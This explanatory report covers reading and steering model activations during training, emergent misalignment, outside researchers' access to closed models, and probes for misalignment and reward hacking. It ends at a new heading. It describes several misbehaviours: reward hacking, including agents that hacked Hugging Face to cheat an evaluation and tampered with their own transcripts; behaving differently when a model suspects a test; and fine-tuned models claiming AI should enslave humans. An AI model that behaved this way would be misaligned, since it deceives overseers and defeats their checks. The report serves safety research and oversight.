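# Reading and changing activations during the training of frontier models

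## What does it mean to read or change a model's activations during training?

A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To make each prediction, it computes intermediate vectors of numbers, called activations, one for every token at every layer. Some methods for understanding or controlling what a model learns use its activations during training. Researchers may read the activations to see whether an unwanted trait is growing, or change them so that training produces different weights, the numbers the model keeps from one use to the next. Both are routine on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Customers can use a closed model only through its owner's service. Some owners sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, but their services do not expose activations, and outside researchers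 have asked for access to them.

### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle, often thousands of times. *Modules* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used neural network library PyTorch, describes this cycle for a toy network. A large language model goes through the same stages.

1. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of example texts layer by layer. Each layer takes in the activations from the layer before and produces new ones. The last layer's activations yield a probability for every possible next token.
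2. The software compares those probabilities with the tokens that really came next and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the model gave the right tokens low probability.
3. In the backward pass, the software works from the loss back through the layers and computes gradients. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly.
4. An optimizer, the routine that applies the gradients, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The next batch follows.

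The backward pass computes gradients for activations as well as weights, because it has to go through the later layers' activations to reach an early layer's weights. An activation's gradient shows how the loss would change if that activation moved slightly in a given direction.

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters of chips, describes how activations build up in memory during the forward pass and are cleared during the backward pass. To save memory, engineers often discard some activations early and recompute them when computing the gradients. Anyone who changes an activation must therefore make the same change in the recomputed copy, or the gradients won't match the original forward pass.

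A researcher who only wants to read activations can also do so after training, using checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during the run. Running a checkpoint on the same text reproduces the activations from that point in training, apart from any randomness the training set-up adds. Changes to activations have to be made during training, because the altered activations must be in place when the software computes the gradients.

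Many fine-tuning runs leave the original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter pairs a large weight matrix with two thin ones, and the model adds the product of the thin matrices to the large one. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million weights, a rank-64 adapter has 512,000. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained rank-64 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 4,681 examples of malicious advice. A run took about 15 minutes on one H100 chip. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, which makes it easy to compare the model before and after training.

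### Where a hook can sit

Most of the methods act on the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer of a transformer (the standard design for language models) reads from and adds to. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, with the rescaling steps left out, one layer does this:

x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

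Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feedforward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both only add to the stream, so its value at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, calls the stream a shared communication channel. A change at layer 20 of a 28-layer model reaches all eight later layers.

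A hook is a piece of code that runs at a chosen layer and can read or change the activation there. PyTorch has forward hooks, which run just before or just after a layer runs, and backward hooks, which run once the gradients for that layer have been computed. If a hook returns a new value, the rest of the computation uses that value. Hooks are also easy to remove. In PyTorch's demonstration, two forward hooks change a layer's output, and removing them restores the original values.

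### Probes and sparse autoencoders

An activation in a large model consists of thousands of numbers that people can't interpret just by looking, so researchers need tools to do it. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations from texts with and without the property and fits a weight for each number in the activation. The weighted sum is the probe's score. Early probes tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues warn against conflating the two.

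A probe needs its property named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of a large stock, many of which can carry a plain description. Its training penalises two things at once, the gap between the original activation and the rebuilt one, and the total strength of the active features:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

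where h is the activation, ĥ the rebuilt version, z the list of feature strengths and λ the weight on sparsity. The stock is larger than the activation itself. Barez and colleagues list sizes of two to 16 times the activation's length, depending on the layer, while Zhang and colleagues give 16 to 128 times as typical. To label a feature, researchers or an automated pipeline look at the passages on which it is most active and infer what they share. The results are uneven. In a poorly tuned SAE, between 10 and 50% of the features may almost never switch on, and the rebuilt activation is never quite the original. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding out what features exist, and probes or other supervised methods when the researcher already knows what to look for.

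### Finding the direction for a trait

Both tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. On this view, the concept's strength is the length of the activation's projection onto that direction, and adding or subtracting the direction strengthens or weakens the concept. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list concepts that models represent nonlinearly.

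If a trait has a direction, researchers can estimate it with little compute by averaging the activations over responses that show the trait and subtracting the average over responses that lack it. For a character trait, the resulting direction is called a persona vector. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Grant and colleagues describe the steps they adopted from it, using "evil" as the trait.

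1. Write two kinds of system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One kind reads "You are an evil assistant", followed by one of five instructions that describe the trait. The other reads "You are a helpful assistant".
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. The questions are open ones that give the trait room to appear.
3. Have a judge, which is another language model, score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Keep a pair only if the evil-prompt answer scores at least 50 and the helpful-prompt answer scores below 50.
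4. For each answer that survives, average the activations at every layer over the tokens of the response, leaving out the prompt.
5. Average over all the evil answers, average over all the helpful ones, and subtract the second from the first. The result is one vector per layer, from which the researcher picks a layer to work at.

Both sets answer the same questions, so the subtraction largely cancels out the subject matter. The judge removes cases where the prompt failed to produce the trait. Leaving out the prompt's tokens keeps the instruction's wording from dominating the average.

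Other papers use the same recipe with small variations. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes it for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B, with the same cutoff of 50. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) extracted vectors for seven traits, using 20 questions and five instructions on each side, but their second prompt asked for the opposite trait instead of ordinary helpfulness. This choice can change the result, because "evil minus helpful" and "evil minus good" may point in different directions. Any other consistent difference between the two sets of answers, such as tone or length, also ends up in the vector.

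### The arithmetic on a small example

Suppose an activation had only three numbers. Two evil answers have average activations of (5, 4, 1) and (3, 6, 1), so their mean is (4, 5, 1). Two helpful answers have average activations of (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 1), so their mean is (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the helpful mean from the evil mean gives (3, 4, 0). This difference has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a vector of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

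For a new activation h = (2, 1, 3), we read the trait by computing the projection of h on v. We multiply each entry of h by the matching entry of v and add the products: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. Both ways of changing h also use v.

| Operation | Formula | Result | Projection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | h · v | (2, 1, 3), unchanged | 2 |
| Add a multiple of v | h + 2v | (3.2, 2.6, 3) | 4 |
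| Remove the component along v | h − (h · v)v | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 |

Adding shifts every activation by the same amount, while removing subtracts the activation's whole projection onto v, so an activation with a projection of 7 would lose 7v. Neither changes the third number, since v has a zero there.

Either change can also distort the readings of other concepts. If an unrelated concept lay along (1, 0, 0), its reading would go from 2 to 3.2 after the addition and to 0.8 after the removal, because its direction overlaps with v. Models appear to store more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and we should expect some spillover of this kind.

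Researchers can also read the gradient along v. If the gradient of the loss at h is (−0.3, −0.4, 0), its dot product with v is −0.5, so moving h by 0.1 along v would lower the loss by about 0.05. A weight update on that example will then tend to strengthen the trait, though indirectly, because the optimizer changes the weights rather than the activation itself.

Strengths in published experiments need careful comparison, because the same coefficient can be mild in one model and drastic in another. Wu and Henriksson add the raw difference of means without rescaling it. In the example above, a coefficient of 2 on the raw vector would add (6, 8, 0), five times the shift in the table.

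### Steering a finished model, and changing one in training

The best-known use of such a vector is steering a finished model. A hook adds the vector while the model writes its answers. Wu and Henriksson did this with three open-weight models answering school examination questions, and the side effects were sometimes large. In the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, steering towards the opposite of each trait lowered answer quality in all seven cases, even when the opposite was "factual" or "serious". In the larger Qwen3-32B, none of the changes in answer quality was statistically significant. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect ends when the hook is removed, and a model that has learned a bad trait still has it.

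The same hook can add the same vector during training, but the effect is quite different because the loss and gradients are computed from the altered activations, and the optimizer updates the weights accordingly. When training ends, the researcher removes the hook, but the changes to the weights remain. Preventative steering adds the vector of an unwanted trait during training to keep the trait from being learned into the weights. Concept-ablation fine-tuning uses the other operation in the table, projecting chosen concept directions out of the activations during fine-tuning.

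Customers of a commercial fine-tuning service can neither read nor change activations during training. They upload a file of examples, perhaps choose a few settings, and get back a model to query. The forward pass, gradient computation and weight updates all happen on the provider's machines, so customers can't place a hook at any layer. The service may also define the loss differently from how a researcher would. Grant and colleagues count the loss on every token of a conversation, whereas the OpenAI service used in an earlier study counts it only on the response. The provider can read and change activations, and Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, include preventative steering among the safeguards that a company could build into its own fine-tuning service.

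### Emergent misalignment

Those safeguards address emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, and no comment pointed the flaw out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Fine-tuning the later GPT-4.1 produced a rate of about 50%.

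Control models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. The effect also differs from a jailbreak, in which training teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, because the insecure-code models still mostly refused those requests.

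Betley and colleagues followed the effect through training by testing checkpoints of an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten steps. Models trained on secure and on insecure code began to diverge in their preference for misaligned answers after about 40 steps. Their skill at the coding task had diverged earlier and kept improving, so the team doubted that stopping training early would fix the problem.

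Emergent misalignment is a convenient test for methods that act during training because the harmful data are narrow and known, and the damage shows up on questions far removed from them. Later work, which Kaczér and colleagues review, has produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, small enough for almost any laboratory to use. A method that kept the model from learning anything would also achieve a low misalignment rate, so Kaczér and colleagues check whether the model still learns harmless tasks and the narrow task in its training data, and whether its answers remain coherent.

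## What access have researchers asked for, and what have they been given?

In 2023, safety researchers outside the AI companies already lacked sufficient access to closed models. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) set out which kinds of access these researchers needed and for what work, including changing activations and fine-tuning with a custom loss.

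### What researchers needed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager collected safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, and added papers that cited those. Filtering both sets for relevance left 66 papers. For each one they recorded the research area, the models, how the researchers had got access to them and which forms of access they had used. They also interviewed 12 researchers and learned of projects that had never started, which a survey of papers can't show.

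Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, described access as a deciding factor in which projects they took on. One studied how models behave after fine-tuning, and the project depended on having a practical way to fine-tune a suitable model. The 66 papers fit this account. Company researchers wrote 37, and 26 of those used only models their own organisation had built. University researchers wrote 18, and only one of those used a model with that kind of internal access.

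The listed forms of access fall into five groups: sampling answers, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background material such as training data or snapshots from training. In fine-tuning with a custom loss, the researcher supplies the function that training minimises, for instance one that adds a penalty for some behaviour. A researcher who modifies activations in place might set some to zero to see what the model does without them, or copy them from one input into the model's processing of another.

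Bucknall and Trager point out that some of this work doesn't require seeing a model's internal values. A researcher could train a probe on activations that stay hidden, or switch off part of a model without learning that part's original values.

The table gives their findings by research area. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model.

| Research area | Papers | Papers using only an API | Access the work depended on |
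|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models follow people's preferences) | 19 | 0 | Fine-tuning of all kinds; families of related models; details of the model's design and training |
| Evaluation (measuring abilities and safety) | 15 | 5 | Repeated sampling; families of related models; for some questions, fine-tuning and training data |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 25 | 0 | Reading and changing both weights and activations |
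| Robustness (resisting attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 7 | 1 | Fine-tuning; gradients; output probabilities |

The robustness row is based on seven papers, so it is weak evidence. The zeros for alignment and interpretability are more informative, although we can't tell from them how many researchers would have used an API that offered more. One interviewee said that for interpretability "you'd need everything", including full access to the model's code.

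Even this long list has no entry for methods that act during training. Bucknall and Trager define modifying as a change made during inference, when a trained model is answering, and they treat fine-tuning separately. Preventative steering and concept-ablation fine-tuning require modifying activations during fine-tuning. A service could let customers both steer and fine-tune a trained model, but preventative steering would still be impossible if the steering hook were off while the service computed the loss.

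A custom loss is limited in a similar way if the service passes only output probabilities to the customer's loss function. The function then can't include a probe's score, because the score depends on activations from the middle of the model.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a research API that offers at least supervised fine-tuning, with more flexible fine-tuning for trusted researchers who could show a need for it. They also wanted output probabilities, model families, versions that stay available, and more information about each model. They left out reading and changing internals because they considered such access sensitive and the methods immature. One of their interviewees thought no interpretability technique was ready to run on the largest models.

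The objection about sensitivity still stands, but the one about immaturity is now much less convincing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since suppressed chosen internal vectors in two of its frontier models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, as part of its own safety testing.

### What evaluators asked for in 2026

Many of the 2026 requests came from evaluators, organisations that test a company's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues) proposed a scale to make it more precise.

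Black-box access, the lowest level, lets the evaluator query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some hidden activations or the probabilities of output tokens. White-box access is full access to the system, including all activations, and is the only level that includes gradients and custom fine-tuning.

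Charnock and colleagues define three levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3, each pairing a kind of model access with a matching amount of information about the model. They match these levels to the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". On that reading, a company could give evaluators state-of-the-art access in 2026 while withholding gradients and custom fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change, and suggest AL3 for models that are a step up in capability or whose release depends on the evaluation.

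Their scale also covers time, which matters for research on training. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator could run many prompts in that time, but would struggle to design, run, correct and rerun a fine-tuning experiment.

In May, Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, made a more specific request in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, written with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. They are concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When the team removed passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate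 fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer can't run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through.

Editing the written reasoning helps only when the model's awareness of being evaluated appears in it. Using probes and a tool that turns activations into text, Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases for Mythos Preview, while the model wrote down such awareness in 0.8%. Someone who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of those cases. Anthropic was examining its own model, and a probe can detect something other than the property it was trained on, so an outside evaluator would have reason to repeat the measurement.

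Apollo Research asked for access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations. If a company steers a model to make it less aware of being tested, Apollo wants evaluators to get a "steerable endpoint", a connection to the model that lets them apply equivalent steering. More generally, Apollo says evaluators should have any form of access that the company's own evaluations relied on, unless the company can show that evaluators don't need it.

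All of this would help someone test a trained model. Even the rule of equal access wouldn't include preventative steering, because the rule covers only what a company used to evaluate a model, and a company would use preventative steering to train one.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that tests of the final model may come too late. A model might show signs of pursuing hidden goals at some point in training and then learn to conceal them, so testing an intermediate checkpoint would reveal goals that tests of the final model miss. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

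The proposal has three parts:

- In checkpoint evaluations, the evaluator tests the model at several points in the run. The company could run a fixed set of tests and return the results, or give the evaluator direct access, which allows follow-up tests.
- In data inspections, the evaluator examines the examples, training environments and rewards that shaped the model.
- In process reviews, the company shares a record of what went wrong during training and what it did in response.

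One suggested pilot would take two neighbouring checkpoints that differ sharply in some worrying tendency, and give the evaluator only the training data from between them. This would be useful for looking for the cause of the tendency, but the evaluator would still be studying a run that the company had designed and finished. To test whether a particular batch of data caused the tendency, someone would have to retrain from the earlier checkpoint without that batch, and Apollo doesn't ask for the right to do so.

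### Using models and studying them

Evaluators are a small part of the outside research community. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum essay from mid-2026, looks at the wider group, which includes academics, independent researchers, grantmakers and people building defences against misuse. It is about the "model access gap", the difference between the models company employees can use and those available to everyone else.

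The author worries most that outsiders will fall behind because AI speeds up the work of anyone who has it. The essay cites a forecast in which the best internal model in February 2029 would speed up software research 84-fold, a model three months older 9-fold, and one six months older 3.3-fold. A delay that matters little to outsiders today could leave them far behind then. These numbers depend on a steep forecast, and the author expects them to overstate the gap, because much outside work gains less from AI than software research does.

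The essay ranks five causes of the gap by how severe the author expects them to be. Companies may withhold their best models, release them late, add safeguards that block legitimate work, or charge more than outsiders can pay. Lack of fine-tuning ranks last because the author expects that companies will already have tuned their internal models well for their own tasks, and that much of the benefit will carry over to other people's.

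One commenter agreed that access was extremely important but distinguished using AI to speed up work from studying AI itself. The commenter wrote that fine-tuning services, access to internals and the ability to write the start of a model's answer seemed much more important for study. They considered access for study about as important as access for use. The essay's author drew the same distinction elsewhere in the discussion and said the essay was mostly about use.

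Fine-tuning's place on the list depends heavily on this distinction. Someone who wants help writing code can work around a missing fine-tuning service by writing a better prompt or waiting for a better model, but a researcher who wants to know how training on insecure code changes a model has to train one. Equal access for use also doesn't guarantee access for study. A university group might get a company's strongest model on the same day and at the same price as the company's employees, and still be unable to read any of its activations.

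Outsiders' access at the time was mixed, according to other replies. One commenter recalled that OpenAI gave out the base version of GPT-4, before its training as an assistant, fairly freely around 2023, while models trained to help without refusing were harder to get. Another noted that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had received GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards for a pre-release evaluation. Apollo did not have a version of Anthropic's Fable without its restrictions on AI research. The essay's author hadn't heard of refusals blocking external safety research, but a researcher replied that safeguards had recently become a huge problem for work on controlling untrustworthy models. None of these examples involved changing a model during training.

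The commenter who separated use from study was fairly hopeful about fine-tuning. They argued that AI companies will want to rely less on trusting each employee, so they will have to build fine-tuning services that leak fewer secrets and are harder to misuse. The commenter thought that extending these services to a modest number of outsiders would then cost relatively little, though some risk of leaks and misuse would remain.

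### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI, by contrast, is reducing public access to fine-tuning. Its deprecations page gives 6 January 2027 as the shutdown date for "Self-serve fine-tuning job creation", with notice dated 7 May 2026, and lists access as restricted until then. Tessl, a software company, says OpenAI first stopped new organisations from creating fine-tuning jobs, then stopped those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and that the January date applies to the remaining customers.

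Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI deprecates their base model, according to a customer who quoted OpenAI's email in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum. Another thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, quotes the same rule, and one participant there takes deprecation to mean the date when OpenAI actually switches the base model off.

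The service's closure affects simpler experiments, such as Betley and colleagues' work on GPT-4o, which was done without access to the model's internals. From January, an outside team will need a private arrangement with OpenAI to run similar experiments on its new models. The closure doesn't affect methods that depend on activations, because the service never gave customers access to them.

Bucknall and Trager treated supervised fine-tuning as the minimum a research service should provide. Researchers can still train models elsewhere, for instance by fine-tuning open-weight models through Tinker, but they can't learn from this how OpenAI's closed models respond to the same data.

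### Evaluators inside the companies

While OpenAI was winding down public fine-tuning, AI companies were promising a few chosen evaluators much more access. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught some recent incidents because the problems arose much earlier in development. It asked for evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. A day later, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reported that frontier companies had committed to "employee-like" access to training, evaluation and deployment.

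Anthropic pledged this level of access first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging the same (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Anthropic's employee-level arrangement with METR followed in October.

"Employee-level" access doesn't specify what METR can do, because permissions can vary among employees. A research engineer at an AI company may be able to read activations, open checkpoints and start training runs, while a colleague in another department can do none of these. If METR's access matches a researcher's, it should include activations and checkpoints. But employee-level access doesn't necessarily include a training run of METR's own to change, or the computing power to carry one out.

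OpenAI's plans are easier to compare because the company and its evaluators have described each one separately. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four groups: Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, METR, and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. The table shows the terms listed for each group, based on the OpenAI passages that Mowshowitz quotes and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

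| Evaluator | Activations | Training checkpoints | Altering a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Not listed | Selected checkpoints | Not listed |
| Goodfire | Covered by "model internals" | Not listed, though the work includes monitoring training runs | Unclear |
| METR | Not listed | Relevant checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not listed |
| Transluce | Not listed | Not listed; many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs | Not listed |

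**None of these terms gives an outside researcher the right to alter a training run.** Goodfire's terms come closest. Its staff will analyse model internals, and OpenAI describes the main purpose as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Debugging could mean that Goodfire finds a problem and OpenAI fixes it, or that Goodfire's staff help change the run themselves. The first seems more likely, because OpenAI names its own researchers as the main audience for the findings and says those researchers will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Even if Goodfire does help change a run, it will be assisting with OpenAI's training, which is very different from a researcher choosing an experiment and publishing the results, whatever they are.

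METR's access is closer to an investigator's, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. It can sample from checkpoints, read records of the model's behaviour during training and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. This work could show when a bad behaviour first appeared. But METR won't be able to measure a persona vector or train a probe if it receives only the text that each checkpoint produces.

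Even a broad right to inspect a training run can't replace the ability to alter it. To find out whether preventative steering works on a frontier model, a researcher needs at least two training runs on the same data, one with the steering vector added and one without. An inspector sees only the run that the company chose to do. If an unwanted trait is weak at the end, the inspector may not be able to tell whether the company's intervention weakened it or it would have stayed weak anyway.

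The terms of access also affect what the public will learn. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to have six Apollo people at OpenAI for four months to study whether training rewards models for subverting human control. Apollo intends to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

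Transluce has a shorter pilot, lasting six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but it will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. Those refusals could be useful to other researchers, since they would show which kinds of access a company won't give even to people working on its premises.

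Transluce acknowledged that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the whole programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agreed that the programme didn't meet the promise, but was glad to see credible groups doing valuable work that OpenAI had allowed voluntarily.

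By early December Apollo itself was complaining about the scope of the assessment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The announced terms leave room for this dispute because they cover "selected" models and checkpoints but don't specify how many or who selects them.

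The narrower scope would be a serious problem for the assessment Apollo had described. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the narrower scope could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against their users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Examining part of one model's training might show that OpenAI had rewarded a bad behaviour there, but finding no such reward would be little evidence about the rest of the training, and even less about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them.

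## What can be learned by reading activations during training?

Letting someone read activations requires less from a company than letting them alter a training run, and much of the work can be done after the run ends. Researchers read activations to track a trait across checkpoints, to predict what a model will learn from a dataset, and to trace a learned behaviour back to the examples that caused it. Much of the evidence comes from Goodfire, one of the four groups now working with OpenAI. Goodfire sells a platform, Silico, based on these methods, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

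### Following a trait across checkpoints

To track a trait during training, a researcher runs the same prompts through each checkpoint, averages the activations and projects the average onto the trait's vector. With the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the earlier example, if the average activation is (2, 1, 3) before fine-tuning and (3, 2, 3) at a later checkpoint, the projection rises from 2 to 3.4.

Such a rise doesn't prove that the model has become dangerous, because harmless fine-tuning moves activations too. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether several projections together could be used to distinguish harmful from harmless fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning four open-weight models, they extracted directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction,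 sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model. They read the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and recorded how far the average had moved along each direction. A small statistical model, fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs, converted the seven numbers into an estimated rate of misaligned answers. An estimate above 6% triggered an alarm.

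The team then fine-tuned the models on three new datasets and compared the alarms with the models' actual answers. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous by the same 6% standard. The table compares the seven traits with other signals.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
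| Total movement, whatever its direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Having seven numbers instead of one doesn't explain the advantage, because seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. In another test, the team trained models on either dangerous or harmless advice about extreme sports. Training on the harmless advice moved Llama's activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous advice, but the monitor's estimate of misalignment was only 21% as high.

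The monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the answers crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four later. Its main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to generate and grade hundreds of answers at every checkpoint. However, the monitor has to be calibrated on runs that went wrong. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data from the calibration set, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

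Reading activations can also reveal changes that ordinary tests miss. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The readings along the seven trait directions moved steadily as that share rose. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest, such as whether it would take resources it didn't need, hardly changed until 90% of the training data was harmful. But with reasoning off, a model trained on 75% harmful data gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often than one trained only on correct advice.

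This shows that a model can pass a behavioural test after its internal state has shifted. But a tester who could switch off the model's reasoning would have found the shift from its answers alone. Kaplan also took the internal readings with reasoning off, so it's unsurprising that the readings agreed with the answers given in that mode.

Following a trait this way requires only saved checkpoints, the starting model, and some earlier runs for calibration. Kaplan trained the models through Together AI's commercial service and read the activations afterwards on a rented server, which was possible because the models were open-weight. With live access, a developer could stop a run as soon as the alarm went off.

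### Watching for reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A second language model can check the transcripts for reward hacking, but this is slow and expensive at scale, and the transcripts aren't always reliable. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), models involved in that incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

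Goodfire built probes to detect reward hacking from activations. They found a direction by taking a difference in mean activations on simple synthetic code examples, much as for a persona vector. To see what the direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only on speed tests. Another described a system that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image.

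The team studied three strong open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks of multi-step tasks. The models hacked in 50 to 96% of their attempts, under a broad definition that includes recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution.

Goodfire reports that the probes caught hacks that a language model reading the chain of thought missed, and that they generalized well beyond the data used to build them. But a detection rate from these benchmarks could be misleading, because if 96% of attempts are hacks, a probe that flags everything is right 96% of the time. Only the other 4%, the honest attempts, can produce false alarms, so measuring the false-alarm rate requires a larger set of honest attempts.

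Probes cost less than text monitors because the model computes its activations anyway. A linear probe adds just one weighted sum per token, whereas a text monitor needs a second model to read the whole transcript. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes probes for a related task, detecting misuse, that matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, probes that averaged over every token missed 99% of attacks in long texts, because the harmless tokens diluted the signal. A design that scored short windows and kept the highest score missed 3%. This choice also matters for detecting reward hacking, because agents' transcripts can run to millions of tokens.

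Sometimes an even simpler check is enough. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which learned arithmetic from a grader with a planted bug. Probes detected the hacks almost perfectly, and so did simple checks such as matching strings in the output. The model learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment can't show whether probes do better on subtle ones.

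Goodfire suggests using its probes to pause a run when hacking starts and to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage hacking. It is still researching how much this would help. Only pausing a run requires live access, since bad tasks can be found from saved transcripts and checkpoints.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

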